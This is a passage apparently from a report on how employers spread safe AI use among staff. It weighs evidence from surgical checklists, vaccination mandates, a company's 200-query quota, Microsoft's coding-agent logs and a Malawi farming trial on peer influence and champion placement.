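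Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and published the results from July 2010. It made only the reporting compulsory, but every hospital adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reported use across the province was 92% between April and June 2010 and at least 98% after that.

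These results conflict less than they seem to. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Most of the pilot's fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer ones it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, though complications there clearly fell. The Ontario data are also consistent with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of dying, but not with the near-halving in the pilot. The pilot may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and staff knew they were being studied.

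The checklist's supporters blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, four of them, including two who had led Toronto's part of the pilot, argue that Urbach and colleagues looked too early and that nobody audited the hospitals' figures. They add that some surgeons dismissed the list until colleagues reminded them to take it seriously. They prefer Scotland's approach, which had a champion at every hospital and continuing checks on how teams used the list. Scotland's surgical death rate was flat for three years, then fell by an average of 0.06% a year, presumably meaning percentage points. But Ontario's rate also fell by 0.06 points between two periods about nine months apart, so the Scottish figure is weak evidence that champions made the difference.

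Their complaint about the figures is stronger. Nobody knows how Ontario's teams really used the list, but researchers have observed teams elsewhere. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room and compared the video with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist's items, but the video showed they had completed only 47%. Staff skipped the closing checks entirely in nine operations, while the records showed them as skipped in only about three.

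The real gap may be smaller, because Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time, and a nurse could have checked an allergy silently in the notes. It could instead be larger, because the staff had agreed to be filmed, which should have made them more careful. The nurse who ticked the boxes was also a member of the team. Turley and Brindle (2026) warn in *Mining the Gap* that hospital audits have a built-in flaw, because the person reporting may be under pressure to report good results.

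This is empty compliance, and it is hard to detect from the figures because a team that ticks the boxes without talking produces the same record as one that goes through every item. It can also lose the checklist's benefit. AHRQ PSNet's *Surgical checklist implementation project* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, covers five hospitals in the United Kingdom, where the National Health Service made the checklist compulsory in 2009. Teams completed the whole list in 62% of operations. The odds of a complication were more than 40% lower in those operations, while partial completion brought no benefit. Some of that difference may arise because teams skip items when an operation is urgent or going badly.

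Close supervision helps get checks done, but it doesn't necessarily make people pay attention to them. Hannam, Glass and colleagues, in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at one of the original pilot hospitals and 100 at a similar neighbour that had adopted the checklist on its own. Teams at the pilot hospital did the checks before the anaesthetic in 96% of operations, against 31% at the neighbour, and the checks before the first cut in 99%, against 48%. But two or more professional groups took part more often at the neighbour, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading the checklist, whereas nurses led it alone at the pilot hospital. An employer that puts one person in charge of checking AI output may likewise get more checks done with fewer people thinking about them.

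Hospitals have also had good results without compulsion. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, deaths after surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary twelve-step checklist programme. AHRQ PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative* reports no change over the same period in hospitals that stayed out. The hospitals that completed the programme were probably better run to begin with, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

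### Flu vaccination

There is much better evidence for making vaccination compulsory. Meghani, Garacci and colleagues surveyed 2,650 US health workers in spring 2025 for *Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel*.

| What the employer did about flu vaccination | Staff who said they had it |
|---|---|
| Required it | 97.3% |
| Recommended it | 73.9% |
| Offered it at work without requiring it | 73.0% |
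| Neither required nor recommended it | 42.6% |

Vaccination coverage is therefore about 30 percentage points higher where employers recommend vaccination or offer a clinic at work than where they do nothing, and about 23 points higher again where they require it. Employers that require vaccination also differ from the rest in other ways, and the respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves. Still, an employer that could get most of its staff vaccinated with a recommendation and a convenient clinic should ask whether vaccinating the last quarter is worth the conflict over a requirement, as it probably is in a cancer ward.

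Data from Finland avoid some of these problems because they cover the same hospital before and after a requirement. Since March 2018, Finnish law has barred health institutions from using unvaccinated staff around vulnerable patients, except in unusual circumstances. At Kuopio University Hospital, flu vaccination rose from 59.5% in the 2015–16 season to 99.6% in 2018–19, as Hämäläinen, Patovirta and colleagues (2021) report in *Support among healthcare workers for the new mandatory seasonal influenza vaccination policy*. The hospital relied on what staff told their supervisors, and anyone who refused faced a transfer away from patients, so some may have lied. But about a fifth of the nurses and a quarter of the doctors answered an anonymous survey, and 95.4% of those who replied had been vaccinated or planned to be.

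Only 49% of nurses supported the vaccination law, compared with 84% of doctors, and 42% of nurses found it coercive. Yet 89% of the people who opposed it had taken the vaccine or meant to. That is good enough for vaccination, because a vaccine works just as well in a nurse who resents it. But a surgical checklist depends on staff talking through the items, and a nurse who resents it can tick every box without saying a word.

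Persuasion alone usually achieves less. *Increasing influenza vaccination coverage in healthcare workers*, a review of 32 publications, found that campaigns relying only on education, or only on vaccination at work, seldom raised coverage above 40%. That is well below the American figures, perhaps because coverage elsewhere starts so low. *Influenza Vaccination Programs for Healthcare Personnel* cites a WHO survey of 26 countries in its European region, where median coverage was 29.5% in 2014–15. It also describes Virginia Mason in Seattle, the first hospital to make flu vaccination a condition of employment, where coverage passed 98% within four seasons despite resistance from employee organisations. One exception is the 2014 campaign described in *An effective strategy for influenza vaccination of healthcare workers in Australia*, which improved on a known rate of 56% without a requirement.

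Some of the programmes that got above 90% let staff refuse the vaccine if they wore a mask or formally declined. This approach would suit shadow AI. An employer could let staff keep using an outside tool as long as they register it and say what they put into it. The inconvenience will persuade some people to switch to the approved tool, and the employer will learn what the others are using without waiting for a leak.

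### The company that required 200 queries a month

An employer that has paid for an AI assistant will be tempted to make staff use it and to count how often they do. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company in China that did both. The company, which they call MedTech Corp to hide its identity, had about 9,000 workers, roughly 5,000 of them in jobs outside production, such as sales, research and administration.

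On 1 March 2025 the company gave those 5,000 people an internal assistant. It had built the assistant on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained it on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of March only 14.8% of staff had sent it a query.

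On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all staff to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, after that. In April 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. Everyone got the order on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried the assistant anyway. But the jump was so sudden that the order probably caused most of it.

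By the end of June, 59.1% had tried the assistant, so about two in five had never sent a query, even though the company had required 200 a month for three months. Either the company enforced the fine loosely or many people were prepared to risk it.

Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query, so they could see how people met the quota. Of the monthly totals for people who used the assistant at all, 12% were exactly 200, and 95% were 220 or lower. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of that month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7 to 8%. Of all queries, 31% were filler, meaning they either repeated the same person's earlier query that month word for word or had nothing to do with work.

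They used a language model to judge which queries were about work, and it agreed closely with three human raters on a sample of 1,000. The true share of filler is probably higher than 31%, because the count of repeats would miss an old question with one word changed, and an invented question about a real product would have passed as work.

#### What happened when the quota fell

After three months the branches passed on complaints that 200 was too many, and in July headquarters halved the quota to 100 without having looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches took as an order and others as a suggestion they could wait to act on. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the lower quota in July and eight switched later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing 200 in December.

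This muddle let the researchers compare the change in each employee's use after a branch switched with the change over the same months in branches that still required 200. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose queries fell by 40 per person in a branch that switched and by 11 in a branch that didn't. Something that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, presumably caused the drop of 11, so the researchers would attribute the remaining 29 to the lower quota.

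The method assumes that the branches would have followed parallel trends if none had switched. This could be wrong because the branches were not randomly assigned. Those that switched had been sending somewhat more queries beforehand (88 per employee per month, against 67), although a gap of that size could be chance. The two groups had similar trends before the switch, which is the best available evidence for the assumption.

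The lower quota cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Filler accounted for 26 of the 29. Other work queries fell by about three, too few to distinguish from no change, though the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 12. Queries the language model rated most relevant to the person's job rose by more than 11 a month. Under the lower quota, filler still made up 18% of queries, and 11% of monthly totals were exactly 100.

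Sales also rose by 7% among the roughly 500 sales staff, the only people whose individual output the researchers could see. They worked in just eight branches, and the plausible range for the increase runs from about 1% to 13%. Gong and colleagues can't tell whether sales staff gained time, used the assistant better, or stopped spending the end of the month on queries instead of closing deals. Saved time alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because even at two minutes each, 29 queries a month take only about an hour.

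The study measured use of the assistant but not whether that use was safe. Its data don't show whether staff typed restricted data into the assistant, checked its answers before acting on them, or used the answers at all. An employee could send 200 queries to the company's assistant and do the real work in a personal ChatGPT account. Someone who is 80 queries short on the last afternoon of the month may be tempted to paste in whatever is open on the screen, including client files. That may be harmless with an internal assistant, but it teaches a bad habit.

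The study also does not show that 100 was the right number, or that a quota is better than none, because no branch abolished it. The company's order did get people to try the tool, which is probably the part worth copying. An employer could require each person to do one real task with the approved tool in the first month, with a colleague there to help, and not count any use after that. This would get people past the first try without giving them a reason to invent questions. It would not guarantee continued use, but the quota may not have done so either, since people who send queries to meet a quota would probably stop when it is removed.

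### Compulsory training

Employers often add compulsory training after an incident, as the NSW Reconstruction Authority did after its leak. The requirement is easy to enforce because software records who has finished a course, but those records don't show whether staff would recognise personal information in a spreadsheet six months later. Even a 100% completion rate could mean as little as the checklist figures in Copenhagen.

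The checklist studies offer mixed evidence on training. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the pilot, the studies with large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or with further checklists covering the patient's whole stay. Ontario required no team training, which seems to explain its poor results, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told the researchers that they had used a special programme or some form of education to introduce the checklist. So an employer can run a training programme and still not change much. In the studies that worked, teams practised the task together, which is very different from each person taking a one-off course at a computer.

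Compulsory training makes most sense where people don't know the rule, and most of the staff Verì interviewed didn't. Fifteen minutes of training would have fixed that, assuming there was a policy to explain. Instead of recording attendance, the employer could give people a few realistic documents, ask which ones they may put into the approved tool, and open the account once they answer correctly. This tests something close to the practice itself. The training has to be short, though, because staff who must sit through a three-hour course before they can log in will be even more tempted to use a free chatbot.

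### Banning outside chatbots

An employer can enforce a ban on outside chatbots on the office network without anyone's cooperation, and in that way the ban resembles a vaccination rule for nurses. But a nurse can't undo a vaccination, whereas an employee can get around the block by using a phone.

The high breach rate that Gillespie and colleagues found under bans could arise even if bans work. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use public chatbots, and a ban persuades 40 of them to stop. All 20 remaining users are breaking the rule, so the breach rate among users is 100%, even though the number of people who might leak something has fallen by two-thirds.

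The 20 who carry on despite the ban now have a reason to hide their use. The Victorian department could see from its logs who had opened ChatGPT. Once a site is blocked, the logs show only failed attempts, not what people do on their phones. A colleague who notices someone still using it also has to decide whether to report them for breaking the ban, which is harder than suggesting a better tool.

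An outright ban is therefore best reserved for work where a single leak would do serious and lasting harm, such as handling Victoria's child protection files. Elsewhere, blocking the most popular tools on work devices and letting staff register exceptions will probably achieve most of the benefit. The block at least interrupts people who had never thought about the risk, and a message on the blocked page can direct them to the approved tool.

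### A clear policy

Staff can't follow a rule they haven't heard of or don't understand. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026), who works for the polling company Gallup, analysed its surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week, after allowing for differences such as age and education. By 2026, only 26% strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy, up from 15% in 2024.

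This finding is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. People who use AI every day are more likely to notice what their employer says about it, and a company keen on AI tends to announce a strategy and buy good tools at the same time. The finding is also about frequent use, which may or may not be safe.

A strategy seemed clearer to employees who received helpful feedback and trusted their leaders, and Makridis concludes that people judge the strategy more from managers' daily behavior than from formal policy. If he is right, a well-written AI policy will do little in a team whose manager pastes client emails into a personal AI account. An employer that makes something compulsory should start with the managers and check them in the same way as everyone else.

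### Choosing what to require

A reasonable test is to make a practice compulsory only if someone else can check fairly easily that it was really done, and if staff can comply and still do their jobs. Flu vaccination passes easily, because it takes a few minutes once a year and an injection can't be done half-heartedly. The surgical checklist fails when the only evidence is a tick. It might pass with a camera in the room, but few offices would accept similar monitoring, and it would be excessive for a draft email. The quota of 200 queries a month failed both parts of the test, because filler counted the same as real work and many staff evidently didn't have that many real questions.

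If a practice fails the test, the employer can often find a related one that passes. Nobody can verify that an employee has read an AI-written letter carefully, but software can stop an AI agent from sending the letter until a person releases it. An employer can also require staff to keep the source for every figure or quotation in a report, so a second reader can check a sample. A signature saying "I have checked this" is the wrong thing to require. The Victorian team manager signed the court report that mentioned the doll, and a signature may make the next reader less careful.

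Some rules may be worth having even if nobody can enforce them. Critics of Ontario's surgical checklist policy concede that public reporting raised the checklist's profile, and a written duty to check AI output gives a colleague something to point to when a document goes out with invented references. So the employer can state the duty plainly, but it shouldn't collect statistics on compliance, because staff will then produce good figures whether or not they check the output.

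How strict a rule should be depends mostly on how much harm a single lapse could do and whether that harm can be undone. Patient records can't be recalled once they have gone to an outside provider, so an automatic block and real penalties for deliberate breaches are justified. Using the wrong chatbot to tidy up a public notice hardly matters, so a reminder is enough. Disciplining staff for both would waste the employer's authority on trivial cases and teach people to hide serious ones.

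An employer can make only some reporting of failures compulsory. It can require staff to report a leak of restricted data immediately, partly because the law may oblige the employer to act on it, and it can penalise anyone who knowingly hides one. But it can't usefully order people to notice near misses. A target for the number of reports would encourage the same filler as the target for queries.

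| Practice | Does it suit a rule? | How strong? | What check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the approved tool | Yes, once the tool is good enough for the work | Block outside tools for the most sensitive teams; elsewhere, require staff to register any they use; set no quota of queries | Network logs on work devices; anonymous surveys for phones |
| Keeping restricted data out | Yes, for kinds of data that the employer can list with examples | Strict: automatic blocks, and discipline for deliberate breaches | Upload filters, and a sample of the approved tool's stored prompts |
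| Checking output and limiting agents | Limits on agents, yes; careful reading, hardly | No agent sends, deletes or publishes without a person's approval; a plain duty to check output, with no form to sign | Agents' permission settings; a second person compares a sample of finished work with its sources |
| Reporting failures | Serious leaks, yes; near misses, no | Immediate reporting of leaks, with penalties only for hiding them; no target for the number of reports | Compare the reports with leaks that come to light through logs or complaints |

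## How a practice passes from one colleague to another

Rules do little to spread habits that an employer can't check, such as reading an AI-written letter properly before sending it. Whether staff pick up such habits depends mostly on the people they work with.

### What a colleague can supply

Sometimes a colleague passes on only information, such as the fact that a feature exists. For *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten regular users of Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024. Seven had ignored the official onboarding videos, and six had learned mainly from colleagues. One programme manager discovered a useful prompt when someone typed it into a meeting chat by mistake.

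A colleague can also show that the practice works in the same job. An insurance clerk can't learn from a vendor's demonstration whether the assistant can handle a real claim file, but the clerk at the next desk can show that it does. One of the ten interviewees wanted Copilot after watching coworkers from a pilot group use it during conference calls. Another used it to write a job description and sent the result round before lunch was over, and colleagues asked how it was done.

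That person then helped them with the first attempt by showing them how. This help matters because people give up quickly. A couple of the interviewees said they would give a new feature about 15 minutes, and some had dropped a feature after one failure. The ten were all active users whom the researchers found through professional networks, and six worked in energy and chemicals, so their accounts can illustrate how colleagues help but not how often.

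Better evidence on first attempts comes from *Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Oster and Thornton, 2011), a study that randomly gave out menstrual cups in Nepal and tracked who used them. After two months, each additional friend with a cup raised a person's use by 18.6 percentage points. Friends seem to have helped mainly by teaching each other how to use the cup, with less evidence that they made each other want one. An AI assistant is a very different product, but it is also awkward at first and gets easier with practice.

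Colleagues also give people a sense of what is normal. A senior manager told Sahni and Chilton that people in the group tried new Copilot features every day because the others were doing it, and called this peer pressure. They were less motivated with another Copilot product, which they had to learn on their own. Teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) also described colleagues making AI use feel normal. But official signals mattered to them too, such as an assurance from the school district that nobody would get into trouble for using AI.

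When people copy a colleague's practice, it's hard to tell from outside whether they do it because the practice seems normal or because they take the colleague's choice as evidence that it works. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated two similar motives among clients of a financial brokerage in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*. A person may copy a friend's investment because the friend's choice suggests that it's a good one, or because they want to own what the friend owns. The researchers randomly decided whether investors who had chosen to buy an asset actually got it. They could then compare people whose friend had only wanted the asset with people whose friend also had it, and they found that both motives mattered. In an office, one colleague with good judgement may be enough to suggest that a practice is worthwhile, but it probably takes several to make it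 look normal.

### How many examples a person needs

An adoption threshold is the number of colleagues a person must see following a practice before adopting it. Someone with a threshold of two, for example, adopts it only after seeing two colleagues follow it. A person's threshold can differ from one practice to another.

Thresholds affect where an employer should put its champions. Take an office of 100 people in ten teams of ten, where people see only how their own team works. The employer has ten champions who already follow the practice, and it can put one in each team or two in each of five teams. The table counts everyone who ends up following the practice, including the champions.

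| Examples each person needs | One champion in each of ten teams | Two champions in each of five teams |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 50 |
| Two | 10 | 50 |

If one example is enough to persuade people, spreading the champions out reaches twice as many people as placing them in pairs. If people need two examples, a lone champion persuades nobody and the practice stays with the ten people who started with it, while each pair still persuades the other eight people in its team. Pairs are therefore the safer choice for an employer that doesn't know how many examples people need, although they don't reach half the office at first.

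People in real teams differ in how many examples they need. Suppose that in every team three people will copy a single example and the other six need two. The lone champion wins over the three, and the six then follow because they have four examples to copy. Ten lone champions reach all 100 people this way, even though most of them needed more than one example. Now suppose that only four of the ten teams have anyone who will copy a single example. The champions reach all 40 people in those teams and stay alone in the other six teams, for a total of 46, slightly fewer than the pairs would reach.

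The better choice therefore depends on a few willing people whom the employer can't easily identify beforehand. The employer could run a small trial first, putting one champion in each of two or three teams and waiting about a month. If nobody takes up the practice, it should place the remaining champions in pairs.

### Two hundred villages in Malawi

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested much the same choice in 200 villages in Malawi. The practice was pit planting, or sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water rather than along ridges. The year before, 9 of 4,004 farmers had done it. It raised the yields of the farmers who learned it in the trial by about 44%, though digging the pits is hard work at first.

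In every village the Ministry of Agriculture set out to train two farmers. Only the way of picking them differed. The researchers had asked households whom they consulted about farming, and used the answers to map each village's contacts. They then assigned 50 villages by lot to each of four rules:

- The extension agent picked two farmers in the usual way.
- The researchers picked the two who would spread the practice furthest in a simulation where people needed about two informed contacts. Both were usually well connected, with many contacts in common, rather like two champions in one team.
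- The researchers ran the simulation again on the assumption that one informed contact was enough. This usually produced one well-connected farmer and another nearer the edge of the village's network, which is closer to spreading champions out.
- The researchers used the two-contact simulation but guessed at people's contacts from where they lived. The farmers it produced were near each other but not especially well connected.

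| Who received the training | Villages where any other surveyed farmer used pits, year 2 | The same, year 3 | Other farmers using pits, year 2 | The same, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent's usual picks | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| One well-connected, one nearer the edge | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Two picked by where people live | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

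After three years, in almost half of the villages where farmers were picked the usual way, the survey found nobody using pits except the trained farmers. The survey covered only about 30 households in each village, so it will have missed some users, but that was true however the farmers were picked. Training two well-connected farmers instead made it much more likely that the practice spread at all.

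The evidence is weaker on whether to concentrate the examples or spread them out. Two well-connected farmers did better than one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network, but the gap could have been chance in both years. In year 2, the same share of farmers had taken up pit planting under both rules. The year 3 figures cover only 141 villages, because training started a year later in one of the three districts, and the differences in the share of farmers using pits were too uncertain to tell any of the rules apart.

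#### Evidence that one example often isn't enough

Beaman and colleagues argue for higher thresholds partly by comparing the results with their simulations. If one informed contact had been enough, about 85% of the villages with the usual picks should have had someone else in the survey using pits by year 2, but only 42% did. The two-contact simulation came much closer for the villages with two well-connected farmers, predicting 70% against an actual 67%. For the other three rules for picking farmers, it predicted less than half, which was somewhat too low for two of them.

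Among individual farmers with no close link to a trained farmer, 5.7% knew how to plant in pits in the first year. People linked to both trained farmers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to know, while people linked to just one were only 1.7 points more likely. The pattern was similar for use in the second year, with gains of 3.9 points for two links and 1.2 for one, on a base of 4.4%. But the difference in use between one link and two could be due to chance, and it had disappeared by the third year. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that people need several sources to learn a practice, but only suggestive evidence that they need several to start using it.

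Their model also differs slightly from the office example because it counts contacts who understand the practice rather than those who follow it. This matters because only 30% of the trained farmers used pits themselves in the first year, even though the researchers promised a gift worth $8 to those who did. If the two trained farmers in each village decided independently, neither would have used pits in about half the villages, and neighbours there could have asked about the method but would have had no field to look at.

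In most offices, people see a little of what other teams do, unlike the sealed teams in the example. Beaman and colleagues illustrate the effect of such links with a network of eight farmers, two of whom get the training. If one informed contact is enough for a farmer to learn, 70% of the possible pairs spread the knowledge to everyone within two rounds. If farmers need two, no pair can inform more than three of the other six, and 40% of pairs inform nobody. Links between teams therefore help a great deal when thresholds are low and much less when they're high.

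#### Which practices need more examples

In Beaman and colleagues' model, thresholds exist because learning takes effort. A farmer who knows only one person with experience of pits may reasonably decide that one person's results, which depend partly on rain, aren't worth investigating. Thresholds rise when people expect less benefit or when each example is less reliable as evidence. Beaman and colleagues suggest that one contact may be enough for a plain fact, such as whether a firm is hiring.

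One colleague is enough to tell another which AI tool the employer has approved, because that is a plain fact. It is much harder to persuade staff to check AI output with a single example. Most checks find nothing wrong, so a colleague who checks everything may just look slow, and one who catches an invented reference may look lucky. Staff would probably need to see several people catch errors before deciding that checking is worth the time. If so, an employer with few champions could spread them out to announce the approved tool and pair them up to teach checking.

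### The coding agent at Microsoft

The largest study of AI spreading among colleagues covers Microsoft's engineers. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tracked which engineers started using Copilot CLI, a tool that writes and changes code from instructions typed into a command window. They used logs from 5 January to 29 April 2026 and left out engineers who had access to a rival tool, Claude Code. For each engineer and each week, they counted how many colleagues had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days and checked whether the engineer opened it for the first time that week.

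| Colleagues who had used the tool | Odds of first use | Odds of still using it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same second-level manager (the manager's manager) | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| A quarter or more of those with whom the engineer regularly exchanged code reviews | 54% higher | Higher by a similar amount |
| The engineer's direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher |

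The comparison in each row is with an engineer in the same broad division of the company, in the same week, who had no such colleagues using the tool.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds that are 216% higher do not make a person 216% more likely to act. The change in likelihood depends on the starting point. If an engineer whose colleagues don't use the tool has a 5% chance of trying it in a given week, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.16 gives odds of 0.166, and dividing that by 1.166 gives a chance of about 14%. From the same starting point, a manager who uses the tool raises the chance to about 9%.

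If those weekly chances held for four weeks, about 19% of the engineers without such colleagues would have tried the tool, compared with 46% of those with many.

The links to continued use are weaker. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying with the tool if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. If half of those who tried it would have stayed anyway, having many colleagues under the same second-level manager who used it would raise that share to about 62%, and having a manager who used it would raise it to 55%. Two weeks is also too short to show much about whether anyone kept using the tool for months.

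People seem to have kept using the tool because it was valuable to them. The engineers who had submitted the most code beforehand had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had submitted none. Engineers who had already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but slightly less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. Similarly, someone used to a personal ChatGPT account might try the company's approved chatbot because the rest of the team has, then return to the old account within two weeks.

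Smaller studies of software developers also find that colleagues matter less later on. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized Italian firms, social influence had little to do with sustained use, while developers used AI more often if they found it easy to use. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) reports that earlier findings on colleagues and management are mixed, possibly because a single survey question about management support misses most of what goes on in a team.

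None of this measures safety, because an engineer counts as a user from the first time they open Copilot CLI, whatever they then let it do. The three researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the tool's maker and, as they acknowledge, encourages the tool's use.

### Acting alike without influencing each other

The Microsoft figures could arise without anyone copying a colleague, even though they look like evidence of copying. Imagine two groups of ten engineers. One manages servers and types commands all day, while the other designs screens in a visual editor. A new command-line tool suits the first group, so six of them try it over a few weeks, each without noticing the others. Only one person in the second group tries it. The logs would show that engineers with many colleagues using the tool were far more likely to start using it themselves.

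Similar people also tend to work together, since managers hire people like those they already have. A whole department may start using a tool because its director demonstrated it at a meeting or told people to use it. Counting only what colleagues did in the previous 14 days doesn't separate these causes from peer influence, because in a group that would have adopted the tool anyway, the slower members will appear to follow the quicker ones.

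Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate influence from similarity, but one of their results suggests that similarity or instructions from above account for a good part of the link. The link was strongest among engineers under the same second-level manager, many of whom may hardly know each other but who share a leader and often a product. If engineers were copying people they know, it should have been strongest among colleagues who review each other's code. This is only a hint, because the two groups overlap and engineers may see each other's tools more in department meetings than in code reviews.

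Much of the other evidence from offices has the same weakness. PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more* summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by Microsoft researchers about AI use in general. Of the quarter of employees who used AI most, 88% described the colleagues close to them as highly influential, compared with 50% of the quarter who used it least. Heavy users have more reason to talk about AI with colleagues, and may credit them for something they would have done anyway.

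The Malawi trial avoids the problem because a lottery decided which farmers got the training. In every village, the researchers worked out whom each of their rules would have picked, including the rules that the village didn't get. They called people "shadow" farmers if a rule would have picked them but they weren't trained. The researchers could then compare two people who each had two friends whom a rule would pick, one in a village where those friends got the training and the other in a village where they didn't. Both people had similar friends and a similar place in village life, so apart from chance, any difference in what they knew about pits must come from the training passing between friends. Nepal's lottery for menstrual cups works the same way.

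These experiments show that peers influence each other, but not by how much in an office, where the 216% figure probably overstates the effect. If colleagues do copy each other at work, a good champion in one team will start a practice that spreads. If the keen teams were going to be keen anyway, the champion will look successful in those teams and achieve nothing in the others, and the employer would do better to find out why the tool doesn't suit those other teams. The simplest way to tell which is happening is to choose at random which teams get champions first.

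### What doesn't get passed on

More people hear about a practice than adopt it. Among Malawian farmers with no close link to a trained farmer, the share who had heard of pit planting rose from 22% to 39% between the first and third years. The share who knew how to do it rose from 6% to 15%, and the share who did it rose from 1% to 4%. By the third year, only about one in nine of those who had heard of the method was using it. An employer that asks staff whether they've heard of the rule on client data may similarly overestimate how many follow it.

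Even people who receive training may not keep following it. The trained farmers also learned to leave stalks and leaves on the field as mulch instead of burning them or feeding them to animals. They did this more than the shadow farmers in the first year, but by the second there was no meaningful difference. Mulching was already familiar in the area, and the gift was for pit planting only. The effect of training may also fade for practices that staff have already heard about and decided against.

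Misunderstandings spread too. Copilot's "one of 30 responses" counter referred to the length of the conversation, but an interviewee in Sahni and Chilton's study said that some colleagues thought they had only ten tries in total and barely used the tool for fear of running out. A wrong belief that a tool is safe for client files could spread just as easily and would do more harm.

The precaution is probably the part most likely to get lost. When someone shows a colleague how Copilot wrote a job description, the colleague sees the prompt and the result, but any checking happens later and alone. Removing a client's name before pasting a document is even less visible, because the finished prompt has no name in it. Staff who want to pass on the safe version have to show the precautions deliberately, by saying aloud what they are taking out and why, and by pointing out a mistake they caught. This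 is an inference from how little of pit planting spread beyond hearsay, and no one has tested the method in an office.

People may also hide their AI use. The software company Atlassian found that colleagues penalise workers who admit to using AI. Workers who said AI had saved them time scored 45% for effort, and those who said they had used it to support the team and client scored 56%, but both groups scored well below workers who didn't mention AI. The stigma nearly disappeared at companies that celebrate AI use. Atlassian sells software to teams, so it has an interest in the subject, but the result is plausible. It means a team could be full of careful users whom nobody sees. Managers who want examples to spread could start by showing their own work with AI, including how they check it.

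### Do unsafe habits spread the same way?

Nobody seems to have measured how unsafe AI habits pass between colleagues, but going by the threshold model, they should spread more easily than safe ones. Colleagues can see that pasting a whole client file into a chatbot saves an hour, while any harm comes later and usually to someone else, so a single demonstration may be enough to spread the habit. Careful checking has no visible reward, so it probably takes more than one example to catch on.

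In the office of 100, the shortcut could spread much further than the safe way. If one person in each team demonstrates the shortcut and one example is enough, all 100 people pick it up. If people need two examples of the safe way, ten equally capable colleagues demonstrating it can reach 50 people at most, and only by working in pairs. An employer that relies on colleagues alone to spread safe practices may find that they spread shortcuts instead.

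The limited evidence loosely fits this picture. The child protection worker in Victoria showed teammates how to use ChatGPT with clients' names in it, and the employee of the large multinational company who renamed files to get past a filter had learned to do so from someone at work. In the study that Fortune reported, staff at more than 90% of companies were using personal AI tools, though no employer ran a campaign for that. But people also hear about ChatGPT from the news and their children, so the figure doesn't show that colleagues spread the habit.

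Secrecy may slow the spread of unsafe habits. People who hide their use of a banned tool don't demonstrate it, so fewer colleagues see it and copy it. This is a point in favour of bans, but secrecy also hides the use from anyone who might have objected.

Bad experiences can also change how colleagues work, if people hear about them. A senior manager in Sahni and Chilton's study said the team had stopped using Copilot to take notes in code reviews, or in any technical discussion, because it had got something wrong once. That one visible failure changed the team's behavior when several examples of careful checking might not have. The team may even have overreacted, since it dropped the tool for this work instead of checking its notes. Most AI failures are much less visible, and a leak that one person keeps quiet about can't make anyone else more careful.

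## Choosing the colleagues who will spread it

An employer that wants colleagues to pass on careful habits has to choose who goes first. It could pick a security expert who knows the rules, an enthusiast who already uses AI for everything, a well-connected colleague, or an ordinary colleague with the same job and workload as the rest. The best trial of this choice suggests that ordinary people can be the most persuasive, provided they have a reason to make the effort, though many managers would probably pick them last.

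### Agents, lead farmers and peer farmers

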